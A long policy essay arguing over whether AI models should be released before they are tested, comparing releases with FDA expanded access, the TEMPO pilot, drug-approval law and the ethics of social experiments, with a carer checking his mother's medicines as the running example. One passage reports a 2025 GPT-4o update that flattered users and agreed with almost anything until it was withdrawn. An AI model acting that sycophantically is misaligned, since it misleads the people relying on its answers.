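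Limbic had tested its system before joining. In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, a general language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, against 3.2 for the general model, and it also scored higher than the human therapists. In a separate test, the part that detects suicidal thoughts and risk to others scored 0.69 on a measure where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. Unpacked is therefore far from untested, but ratings of single sessions don't show whether patients get better over weeks of treatment, which the pilot should help to show.

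Cadence raises a different problem because it makes the software, provides the care and employs the clinicians who review the software's proposals. Those clinicians may find it harder to reject a proposal when their employer sells the product. Dexcom's device, by contrast, goes to clinicians who work for other organisations. Innolitics suggests watching how often Cadence's clinicians overrule the software. This would be useful because a reviewer who approves nearly everything adds little protection.

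It is also unclear what happens if a company does not keep its side of the exchange. The FDA expects participants in its digital health pilot to apply for authorisation eventually, but Hogan Lovells found no limit on how long a device could stay in the pilot and no stated consequence for poor or inconclusive results. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* identifies the ability to charge for a device still under investigation as a possible advantage for companies.

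The case for TEMPO looks stronger given how little evidence ordinary clearance can require. Makers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study which found that only three of 1,357 cleared AI devices had been evaluated for outcomes such as illness, death or readmission to hospital. Even a modest TEMPO study could give patients more information than they get from ordinary clearance.

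The FDA is considering a similar trade more widely. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, it raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) gives examples of such monitoring, including repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review a sample of the system's output. This would not cover the man's chatbot, since general commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit, as MedTech Dive notes.

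### Sorting medical AI by risk

TEMPO admits devices one by one, while *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, by Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, proposes a general method that hospitals could use for any AI system. Sandefur quotes Savulescu, a bioethicist, on delayed cures in defence of the right to try, but under this proposal hospitals would have to do much more than check that patients are willing.

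A hospital first asks whether there is a reasonable scientific case for using the system. It then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, such as biased data or equipment that won't work with the software. Finally it weighs the harms and benefits and puts the system in one of three categories.

- Standard use adds no risk beyond what current practice already accepts. The hospital can start using the system directly and monitor it. One example is software that drafts discharge summaries.
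- Innovative use departs moderately from current practice. It needs approval from a research ethics committee, human oversight and a study comparing it with existing methods, such as a randomised trial. Allen and colleagues put AI for emergency triage here.
- Experimental use departs further and is more uncertain. It needs ethics approval and close oversight too, but starts with smaller studies of safety and usefulness. Their example is choosing embryos for IVF.

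If patients deal with the system directly, they must also be free to refuse it. The main worked example is Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would discuss an operation with patients before they agree to it. Allen and colleagues class it as innovative. At first, staff would evaluate every conversation and the surgeon would review the patient's consent. Later they might check only the difficult cases. Under the bargain, supervision is supposed to decrease as evidence builds up.

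The arithmetic is less convincing. Allen and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity and by the uncertainty of those estimates, defined as one divided by confidence. Halving confidence from 1 to 0.5 therefore doubles the risk, which is sensibly cautious. But they calculate expected benefit in the same way, so halving confidence in a promised benefit would double that benefit, and poor evidence could make a system look better. They set no numerical cut-offs and leave the final weighing to discussion among clinicians, which limits the effect of this flaw, but a hospital should not apply the formula literally.

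The proposal also lets a hospital go ahead when experts reasonably disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, partly because use can help settle the question. It therefore favors early access more than a rule requiring proof of safety would. A hospital that wanted the man's model to advise patients on eight medicines would probably have to treat it as at least innovative, with an ethics committee and a pharmacist checking answers, safeguards he doesn't have when he gets the same advice at home.

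### OpenAI's version of the bargain

AI developers make a similar argument, which OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, set it out in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). No company can predict in its laboratory everything people will do with a model, so OpenAI wants to release weaker systems first and learn from them while mistakes do less harm. This also gives the public and lawmakers time to adjust. A company that worked in secret until it had a very powerful system might have only one chance to get its safeguards right.

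In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI published an explanation and said it would sometimes let users opt in to testing a model before launch. The episode supports the case for access, because use revealed a fault that testing had missed, and OpenAI published and acted on what it learned. But most people who received the update had not volunteered to test anything. The opt-in phase is closer to a bargain, because those who join know what they are agreeing to.

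Iterative deployment also comes with weaker promises than expanded access does. OpenAI says that it will learn from use, but its argument does not commit it to measuring anything in particular or publishing bad results. Much of the expected benefit goes to the makers and users of later, more powerful models, which fits an argument from fairness to later users better than one from reciprocity. The benefit also depends on how similar successive models are. If the next model is much more capable, or arrives before the company has studied the last one, the lessons may not carry over.

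### How far the medical comparison holds

The table compares expanded access and TEMPO with an ordinary experimental release, like the one the man is using.

| Feature | Expanded access | TEMPO | Experimental AI release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Serious or immediately life-threatening disease | A listed chronic condition | None required |
| Lack of alternatives | Required | Not required | Not required; often an older model is available |
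| Gatekeeper | Doctor, FDA and ethics board | FDA and a supervising clinician | Usually none beyond the terms of use |
| Numbers exposed | From one patient to thousands, with more evidence for larger groups | Medicare patients in ACCESS, with about ten manufacturers per clinical area | Possibly millions at once |
| Stable product | Usually the same drug throughout | Software that may change | The developer may change or withdraw the model at short notice |
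| Data returned | Side effects and summaries of results, to the FDA | Real-world data and interim reports, to the FDA | Whatever the developer chooses |

Need is the most obvious difference, since expanded access can allow grave risks only because the disease may be worse. Defenders reply that people don't need to be desperate to accept a small risk, and TEMPO is an example. It is open to patients with mild chronic conditions because the FDA tries to keep dangerous devices out. But the agency looks at evidence before it decides a device is safe enough. A developer that has tested nothing can't defend its release by saying the risks are small, because it doesn't know whether they are. This version of the bargain therefore requires some testing before access, though much less than full approval would.

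The older model's weakness with long lists is a reason to let the man try the new one. It would help more if the developer told him that neither model can replace a pharmacist.

Gatekeepers are harder to replace. A clinician can keep a suicidal patient out of Unpacked, but a public chatbot may not detect that someone is suicidal until the conversation is under way. Developers can limit access in other ways, such as by inviting a small group first, blocking some uses or admitting only organisations with a particular purpose, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. These measures limit how many people a fault can harm, but they don't replace a good doctor, who considers whether the product suits each person and makes sure that he understands the risk.

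Defenders can argue for release on the grounds that some failures may be practically impossible to find without a very large number of conversations. Suppose a model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations has only about a 3% chance of including it, while a service with a million conversations will produce about ten cases every day. But the developer learns from those cases only if someone recognises them, and a confident wrong answer about medicines looks much like a correct one. The argument also doesn't explain why the first release has to reach millions. Mistakes that happen once in 100 conversations would show up among a few hundred people, and the developer could fix those before inviting more. The tiers of expanded access follow the same logic.

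Changes to the product also weaken the bargain. Evidence about a drug usually remains relevant for years, but a developer may replace its model a month after users helped to test it. Defenders reasonably answer that this is also an advantage, since a company can repair software overnight, unlike a pill. Limbic partly addressed the problem by testing its safety software with four different language models, and found that performance varied much less than it did among the models on their own. A developer without that kind of evidence would need to repeat its main tests after each important change, because its published figures would otherwise describe a model no longer in use.

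The last row of the table is the easiest to change. Nothing about AI prevents a developer from checking a sample of answers, publishing the error rate and telling users about it, but companies may lack a reason to do so. In expanded access, a drug company can generally charge patients no more than its direct costs, plus some administrative costs in larger programmes. It has to finish its trials and win approval before it can sell the drug at a profit. A developer can charge full price for an experimental model from the first day, so it may have little to gain from finishing tests that could reveal problems. To make the exchange work, someone would have to impose consequences for not delivering the evidence. For example, a regulator could cap the number of users until the developer publishes its results, or set an expiry date on permission for the release.

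## The case for evidence before access

People who hold the third position want AI to be adequately tested before it becomes generally available, as new drugs are, even if users like the man with his mother's prescriptions would gladly skip the wait.

Supporters often defend such rules as protection against bad choices, and Flanigan attacks this defence. But supporters can also defend the rules while assuming that everyone chooses sensibly.

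### How sensible choices leave everyone ignorant

Suppose 10,000 people develop a disease each year, and a new drug for it has just finished early testing. There is a 40% chance that the drug works and adds two years to a patient's life, and a 60% chance that it takes one year away. A patient who takes the drug gains 0.2 years on average (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1), so taking it is a reasonable gamble.

A trial with 1,000 patients would settle whether the drug works, but half of them would get the standard treatment, so a place in the trial is worth only 0.1 years. One extra volunteer also makes almost no difference to the result. If the drug is on sale, each patient does better by buying it, and few enrol. The company has little reason to pay for a trial either, because it is already selling the drug and the result would have a 60% chance of ending those sales. The next 10,000 patients then face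 the same gamble, knowing no more than the first patients did.

With a trial result, later patients would take the drug only if it worked, and would gain 0.8 years on average instead of 0.2. That is an extra 6,000 years of life for each year's patients. But the first patients would be worse off. If the drug stays off the market for a year while the trial runs, 9,000 people each lose an expected 0.2 years and the 1,000 in the trial lose half that on average, a total of 1,900 years. Someone who didn't know whether she would fall ill this year or in five years would want the rule, though someone already ill might not.

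Economists call a trial result a public good because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Banning sales of a drug until its trial is finished gives patients a reason to enroll, since that becomes the main way to get the drug, and gives the company a reason to complete the study, since it can't profit otherwise. In a 2025 talk covered by the Center for Biosimilars, the law professor Christopher Robertson called this principle "proof before profit" and said the FDA's real purpose is to produce knowledge that patients and companies would not produce on their own.

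People disagree about how often early access leaves trials short of volunteers. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Right-to-Try Does Not Undermine Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that it doesn't. Robertson's *Paying for Unapproved Medical Products* (2020) notes a different obstacle, the expenses that volunteers must pay themselves. The point about companies holds either way.

### Why sellers avoid bad news

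*Dangerous Times* (Kapczynski, 2018), a law review article that builds on work by Rebecca Eisenberg, explains what companies do when nobody makes them look for harm. A company with a patent will pay for favorable evidence about its drug because it alone collects the extra sales, but it has strong reasons to avoid unfavorable evidence. A rival could pay for the unfavorable evidence instead, but every other rival would benefit from it too.

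Merck's painkiller Vioxx is her main example. The company's scientists worried early on that it might damage the heart, but Merck designed none of its approval studies to measure that risk. The drug was on sale from 1999 to 2004, and nearly 30,000 people brought claims over heart problems. The decisive evidence came from new studies that Merck had to run to seek approval for another use. Lawsuits alone would not have been enough, because patients need evidence of harm to win them.

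Companies can also withhold bad results. Researchers compared the FDA's files on antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA judged 38 of 74 studies (51%) positive, while 48 of the 51 studies in the journals (94%) reported positive results. Flanigan hopes that insurers would demand better evidence, but Kapczynski expects them to examine mainly expensive drugs and to look for reasons not to pay. An insurer that published its findings would also let its competitors use research they hadn't paid for.

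The FDA critique *Where Is the Market Failure Argument for the Interventions We Have?* concedes that the public-good argument has some merit, but points out that it also applies to Underwriters' Laboratories, a private body that certifies product safety. The comparison is limited because a laboratory can buy a toaster and test it, whereas a drug reviewer needs thousands of patients or the company's confidential data. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to the economist Sam Peltzman, adds that without a referee to set standards, cheap, weak trials drive out expensive, good ones. It also warns that a referee can demand too much and make research too costly.

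The argument so far supports requiring companies to do studies, but not yet requiring those studies before they sell. Timing matters because regulators have more leverage while a company is still waiting for permission to sell. Kapczynski cites a study of 22 drugs that the FDA approved on a fast track between 2009 and 2013, in which companies finished only half of the required follow-up studies within three years.

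### The 1962 law

Before 1962, the FDA reviewed new drugs for safety, but a company could start selling a drug after sixty days if the agency did not object. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 because he was worried about drug prices and thought manufacturers were misleading people about their products. After news of thalidomide broke, Congress quickly passed an amended version of his bill. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Drug-Approval Clinical Trials in the Age of Precision Medicine* recounts that the new law required "substantial" evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" trials. A drug could no longer reach the market just because the FDA had not objected.

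A critical history from the Mercatus Center makes the same objection as Sandefur, that thalidomide was a failure of safety, not effectiveness. That objection is fair if the law was a response to thalidomide, but Kefauver had already been complaining that companies made claims nobody could check. Requiring controlled trials addresses that complaint well.

### What is left of the charge of paternalism

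The public-good argument justifies limiting your choices by their effect on what other people can learn, whereas a paternalistic rule overrides your judgement about what is good for you. Kapczynski thinks the FDA's rules fit the public-good argument better. A doctor may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, even though such uses are riskier, but the company may not advertise it for that use. The FDA lets nearly every seriously ill patient who asks take an experimental drug, but has not let companies market these drugs. These rules put the pressure on companies, which, unlike patients, can run trials.

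The philosopher Alex John London reaches a related view from research ethics. *For the Common Good* (2021) treats research as a shared undertaking that gives hospitals, regulators and other institutions the knowledge they need to serve people's basic interests. If that is right, agreement between a buyer and a seller isn't enough to justify the sale of an untested system, because other people will depend on evidence that the sale makes harder to get.

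None of this will console a dying patient who won't live to see the trial's result. She has to go without the drug while researchers gather knowledge that will help other people. The best answer is to make an exception for her, as expanded access does, and to keep such exceptions limited enough that the trial can still be completed. An AI developer can't justify a release open to everyone in this way, because such a release is not a limited exception.

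### From drug trials to AI models

The comparison with drugs is weakest on the need for trial volunteers, because pharmacists can check a model's answers on stored prescription lists without keeping the model from anybody. Other questions, such as whether people manage their medicines better with a chatbot than without one, do need a control group, which is hard to recruit once everyone has the chatbot. Outsiders can also test a public chatbot for the price of a subscription, which nobody can do with a drug. But they can start only after the release, and the developer may replace the model before they finish.

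Companies' incentives are at least as bad in AI as in medicine, because a careful developer can lose customers to its rivals. Each company might prefer that they all test, but still not want to be the only one that does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar point about safety in general, writing that even if most companies behave safely, one defector is enough to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

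Frequent model changes also complicate approval. The FDA partly solves this for medical software by agreeing with the maker in advance on what the maker may change and how it will check the result. The National Health Council, which represents American patient groups, wants every update to meet performance benchmarks approved beforehand. Developers would need new test cases periodically, because a model can improve on a particular test without getting better at the job.

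### Proposals to approve AI models

Several groups proposed an FDA for AI before the current wave of bills. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that developers of large general-purpose models should have to show a regulator that the models are safe before releasing them. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute in New York, argued that the FDA's power over market entry is valuable partly because it makes companies produce information.

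In June 2026 a leading developer asked for something close to this. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and took the Federal Aviation Administration as its model. It called for outside tests of the largest models and for the government to have the power to block a release. Amodei had previously favoured disclosure rules because, he argued, nobody yet knew which risks to test for.

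The US government took a softer approach in a June executive order, which set up a voluntary framework for developers to give it access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secret tests may stop a dangerous model, but they don't inform the public, which is much of the reason for requiring evidence before access.

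| 2026 scheme | Who examines the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The federal government, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order itself |
| White House accord, September | An outside evaluator that checks the company's controls | The company |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill | For the largest developers, private assessors licensed by the government | The commerce secretary, over an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
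| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Amodei's principles, November | Government agencies or licensed outside bodies | The government, over an unacceptable risk to the public |

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single way of testing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

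*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, contains the most detailed of Amodei's proposals. It opposes a pause but calls for a law with five elements. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or begin using it internally, as well as before they sell it. They would submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The last element, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), would let authorities stop a model that fell short of the safety standards for its capability level. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules, a stronger protection than patients have under the federal Right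 to Try Act.

Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the October draft a judge could halt a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the November essay, he predicted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that the company would keep opposing strong laws.

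Even the strongest of these proposals would do little for the man. The tests Amodei wants concern biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. A model could pass all of them and still miss one dangerous drug combination in every 200 lists. Starting with catastrophes makes sense because they would kill people who never agreed to use the model. But the FDA also examines ordinary harm to a product's own users, which the 2026 proposals mostly leave out.

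### Deaths from delay

Waiting for evidence can kill people. *Quotations* excerpts the economist Dale Gieringer, who estimated in 1985 that the FDA's delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, while its rules prevented perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. Econlib's *scott alexander on the fda* describes a smaller case, in which the agency did not approve an improved feeding fluid for babies with a bowel disorder until 2018. The blogger Scott Alexander counts twenty years of preventable deaths before the approval.

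Regulators may also fail to notice such mistakes. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that a bad drug leads to complaints, lawsuits and reviews, whereas a good drug that nobody can buy leaves no visible victims. Vioxx partly counters this argument, since complaints about it took years to have any effect. A wrong answer from a chatbot could be even harder to trace.

If the drug in the earlier calculation had a 90% chance of working and everything else stayed the same, a year's wait would lose about 16,000 years of life. The trial's result would save only 1,000 for each later year's patients, so it would take 16 years to make up the loss. A regulator should therefore demand less proof when a product is very likely to be good and the alternatives are bad. Gieringer compared the FDA with regulators in other countries, so his figures are better evidence for a faster regulator than for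 having none.

The man has other options, and he might not have to wait long either, because tests on stored cases are quick. Amodei puts the usual regulatory path for a drug at seven to eight years, and the voluntary framework gives the government at most 30 days with a model. An AI companion that people talk to every night would take much longer to study properly, and its developer would have more reason to complain about the delay.

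### Small developers and long queues

Large companies can afford tests that would ruin small ones. amuseonx's newsletter essay *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares AI assessment to bridge inspection in a city where only three firms may inspect and each appointment takes nine months, a shortage that would work like a ban. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by requiring licensed assessors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

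A deadline for the assessor would shorten the queue, but systems could be released before their evaluations were finished. One June proposal would require a federal evaluation before release but let the developer go ahead if the evaluators ran out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of such a safeguard depends on the agency's staffing. It suggests that with roughly five frontier companies, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry.

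If evidence is a public good, taxpayers also have a reason to pay for some of it. Public money could fund a set of prescription cases and pharmacists to mark the answers, so that small developers could test their systems for free. This makes more sense than exempting small companies from testing, because a bad answer about medicines is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company.

### Safe enough for what?

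The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label, but a general-purpose model has no such list, and nobody agrees on what it would have to do to pass. Senators have discussed making developers prove that they take reasonable precautions, but Reuters could not find out what "reasonable" would mean (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, republished by Ya Libnan, 2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model is, so approval could let companies carry on as before with official backing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports required risk reports but doesn't see how to write a rule that a determined company would find hard to game.

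These are serious problems for a single verdict on a whole model. A regulator could judge particular uses instead, and let a developer promote its model for advice on medicines only after testing it for that use. People could still ask it about medicines, just as doctors can prescribe a drug for an unapproved use. But a federal appeals court held in 2012 that the FDA may not restrict a drug's promotion merely because the use is unapproved, and courts might reject a similar rule for AI. A developer with a popular chatbot also hardly needs to advertise what it can do, so a rule for AI would probably have to cover uses that the developer knows are common, whether or not it promotes them.

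Regulators can also refuse a clearly bad product without agreeing on a complete definition of a good one. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of a model that had failed its safety tests. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli said nobody would debate whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the decision, but did not want such choices to depend on the company alone.

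### Testing with people before general release

Barez also said that tests can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and Baronchelli's research suggests that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict how they behave in a group. Similarly, some early software for reading medical scans did well where its makers had developed it, then struggled in hospitals with different equipment and patients. Supporters of early release conclude that developers have to learn from real use.

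Drug trials, however, also involve real use, by a limited number of people whom researchers follow closely. Requiring evidence before general access still allows that kind of study. A few hundred carers could try the man's model for a month while a pharmacist checked every answer before anyone changed a dose. The developer would open it to the public only if the error rate stayed below a limit set in advance.

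## The case for treating a release as an experiment on people

If a university ran that month-long pilot with federal money, an ethics board would normally have to approve it first. The researchers would explain the study to each carer, let people leave whenever they liked, and tell them whom to call if something went wrong. The developer doesn't have to do any of this if it skips the pilot and opens the model to a million people. People who hold the fourth position think this is backwards, because a company that releases a poorly understood system is finding out what the system does by trying it on people. They think the company should meet the conditions of ethical research, which a click on the terms of service doesn't satisfy.

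The philosopher John Danaher gives the example of the iPhone on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2016). Apple put it on sale although nobody knew what would happen once almost everyone carried a smartphone. If Steve Jobs had been launching a cancer drug, the public would have insisted on a decade of trials.

### Engineering as a social experiment

The idea goes back at least to *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook that Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger first published in 1983. They described engineering as social experimentation, because engineers cannot fully predict what their products will do, and concluded that the people affected should give informed consent. Since engineers often can't identify those people in advance, Martin and Schinzinger allowed a group with similar interests and exposure to the risk to consent on their behalf, provided that the information a rational person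 would need is widely available.

*Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) examines how well consent carries over from medicine to technology. Patients and doctors mostly share the aim of health, but people disagree about what technology is for. Opponents of 3G phone masts in the Netherlands, for example, saw no need for a network that mainly added games and video. Medical researchers also test products under controlled conditions, so experts describe the risks in fairly uniform ways. Estimates of technological risk depend on assumptions about how people will use a product. Finally, a patient who goes to a doctor has already accepted the basic premises of medicine, while someone who lives near a new mast may not have accepted anything about the technology.

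Asveld concludes that technology needs more public debate than medicine does, including about whether a product is worth having, but that individual decisions should carry less weight. A chatbot falls somewhere between her two cases. The man chose the experimental model much as a patient chooses a doctor, and he might resent being told that other people's views should outweigh his. But he had no agreed description of the risks to base his choice on.

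*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, by the Delft University of Technology philosopher van de Poel (2015), sets out the most detailed conditions. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google's camera-equipped glasses were experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, people have long experience of running reactors but very little of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. Laboratory tests don't settle whether a technology is experimental, so even an AI model with a long system card could count as experimental.

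Van de Poel starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel prefers to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust, while many others try to escape the dilemma with better forecasts.

He doesn't think informed consent can be the main test of such an introduction. Some risks, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, fall on everyone nearby, and requiring each person's consent would give each of them a veto. With a new technology, the information needed for consent may also not exist. He therefore turns to four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. Under these principles he sorted the articles of the Nuremberg Code (written after the trials of Nazi doctors),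 the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule (which governs much American research on people), then adapted the obligations in them to technology.

### Sixteen conditions and a chatbot

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first; monitor, with care for privacy; be able and willing to change or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine resilience |
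| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimised bodies; give people influence over the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

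These duties hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and van de Poel warns against using them as a checklist. This leaves room for judgement in hard cases, but it also lets a company decide for itself that its case is hard.

The month-long pilot with carers would meet several of the conditions if the developer first tested the man's model on stored lists and said in advance what would make it stop the pilot. Suppose 300 carers each submit one list, and the developer promises to stop if the pharmacists find three dangerous mistakes. A model that makes such a mistake on one list in 50 would reach that limit about 94% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a model that makes one on one list in 1,000. If the developer chose the limit after seeing the results, it could always blame three mistakes on bad luck.

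Stopping the experiment also has to remain possible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Even the ability to switch a model off is less useful once hospitals and other companies have built products on it, which is why van de Poel wants to avoid lock-in.

Approval is probably the hardest condition to meet. Van de Poel replaces individual consent with collective approval, so neither a safety committee inside the company nor a paid evaluator would be enough. A regulator answerable to an elected legislature might qualify, but ordinary chatbots have no such regulator in the United States. For a model released worldwide on the same day, it isn't clear which country's approval would count. Because a majority might approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people, Van de Poel also adds the rights to influence the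 experiment and withdraw from it.

Whether a release is fair depends on who uses the model first and why. People without a pharmacist nearby may rely on its answers most and so suffer most from its early mistakes, while later users and the company benefit from the corrections. The developer could give those early users free access to a pharmacist and compensate anyone injured by a wrong answer. Terms that exclude all liability would make the release less fair, because injured users would have to bear the loss themselves.

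### Whether a release is an experiment at all

Critics doubt that van de Poel needs the word "experiment". *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), his reply to the philosopher Martin Peterson, summarises Peterson's objection to replacing the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether it is an acceptable experiment. Peterson's *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) criticises three possible reasons for making this change. Oxford University Press' chapter summary for Peterson's textbook, *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, notes that no institution has formally tried the idea.

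The new question may be easier to answer, because an inspector could find out on release day whether the developer has a monitoring plan and a way to stop, while nobody can know then how a chatbot will change the way a country takes its medicines. But good monitoring wouldn't justify releasing a product that nobody should want, and one of the sixteen conditions requires a reasonable expectation of social benefit. Judging that means answering part of the old question, so Peterson's point still has some force.

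In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, Kroes (2015) sees control as the problem with treating a release as an experiment. In the natural and social sciences, experimenters stand outside the system they study and control its conditions. Kroes argues that nobody stands outside a new technology in this way when it depends on laws, institutions and the people who operate it to work. This seems truer of nuclear power than of a chatbot. A chatbot's developer can give two groups of users different versions, record every conversation and switch one version off, although it can't control what people do with the answers.

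In *Experiments*, Hansson (2015) defines an experiment more strictly, as an intervention set up so that its results are at least partly predictable and repeatable. He describes how Israel raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres per hour in 1993, and to 110 in 1995. The head of the road safety authority called the increase an "experiment", but it had no study design, no rules for judging the results and no set point for ending it early. Doctors asked for the kind of ethical review that medical experiments get, but the government ignored them, and more people died on the roads.

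By this definition, a developer runs an experiment when it randomly assigns users to two versions of a model and compares the results, but not when it releases a model to everybody and waits for complaints, even if it calls the model "experimental". Defenders of the fourth position can accept this and say the second kind of release is worse, since users run an experiment's risks and nobody gains the knowledge a proper experiment would provide. Their case for research protections then can't depend on the word "experiment". A fairly good reason that doesn't is that these protections exist because researchers expose some people to uncertain risks partly for the benefit of others, and developers do the same in many early releases.

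### Mollen on research in the real world

Another Delft philosopher, Mollen (2025), sets the dispute aside in *LLMs beyond the lab*. He lists Hansson among those who think people now apply the idea of experimentation too broadly for it to be useful in analysis. Mollen considers only research that companies and public bodies carry out with AI in the places where people would use it, such as schools and offices, so his argument doesn't depend on treating every new technology as an experiment.

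Mollen thinks such research is necessary because the alternatives fall short. He points to the gap between test results and real use, and adds that developers write benchmarks for abilities they already know about, so they may miss others. A test may be meant to measure something like fairness without a clear account of what fairness is. And no test of a model alone can measure its effects on society, such as how many jobs it replaces.

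Forecasts have different weaknesses. Experts can work towards a consensus about a technology's effects, but societies are too complicated to predict confidently, and exciting scenarios can draw attention away from likelier ones. Mollen counts worries about superintelligence among the exciting scenarios, which is harder to defend now that developers are asking for laws against catastrophic risks. He adds that language models are unusually hard to predict because their size makes them opaque and larger models may show abilities that smaller ones lacked. Researchers dispute whether those abilities appear suddenly, but either way nobody has a full list of what a model can do.

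According to Mollen, studying a model in use can teach researchers several things:

- How it performs in a particular setting. New York City's schools, for instance, tested language models for planning lessons.
- Whether it does better than another model or a person. In a 2023 study with 112 Harvard students, phishing emails written by people fooled far more of them than AI-written ones did, though newer models might do better.
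- What an organisation needs in order to use it responsibly, such as rules for staff or a way to mark AI-generated text.
- What effects emerge over time, including effects on people's rights, while the trial is still small enough to limit the damage.

Mollen then examines the ethical problems under the same four principles that van de Poel used.

On non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, Mollen points out that researchers in an open setting may not know whom they have affected. If the man's mother falls after a wrong answer about her tablets, the developer probably won't hear of it and so can't compensate her. Mollen also questions how much good early detection does. A developer can't change a language model after one bad outcome as simply as a manufacturer can redesign a toaster or a car after a specific fault. Often monitoring can achieve no more than a recall. A school or hospital that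 pays for access to someone else's model can't change it, and can only decide how to use it or stop.

The earlier argument that a company can repair software overnight is only partly right. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days, but withdrawing an update doesn't fix it. A developer that learns of one dangerous answer about blood thinners can quickly block similar questions. If it retrains the model, it must check that the correction works for differently worded questions and hasn't made other answers worse. Monitoring is still worthwhile, but a developer shouldn't count on a quick repair when deciding how many people to expose.

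Beneficence, the duty to do good, raises the question of who decides what to study. Companies now do much of the research on AI, and Mollen worries that they will favour questions that help them make money. The developer of the man's model has an obvious reason to find out whether carers keep using it, but less reason to pay for a study of whether their relatives stay healthy.

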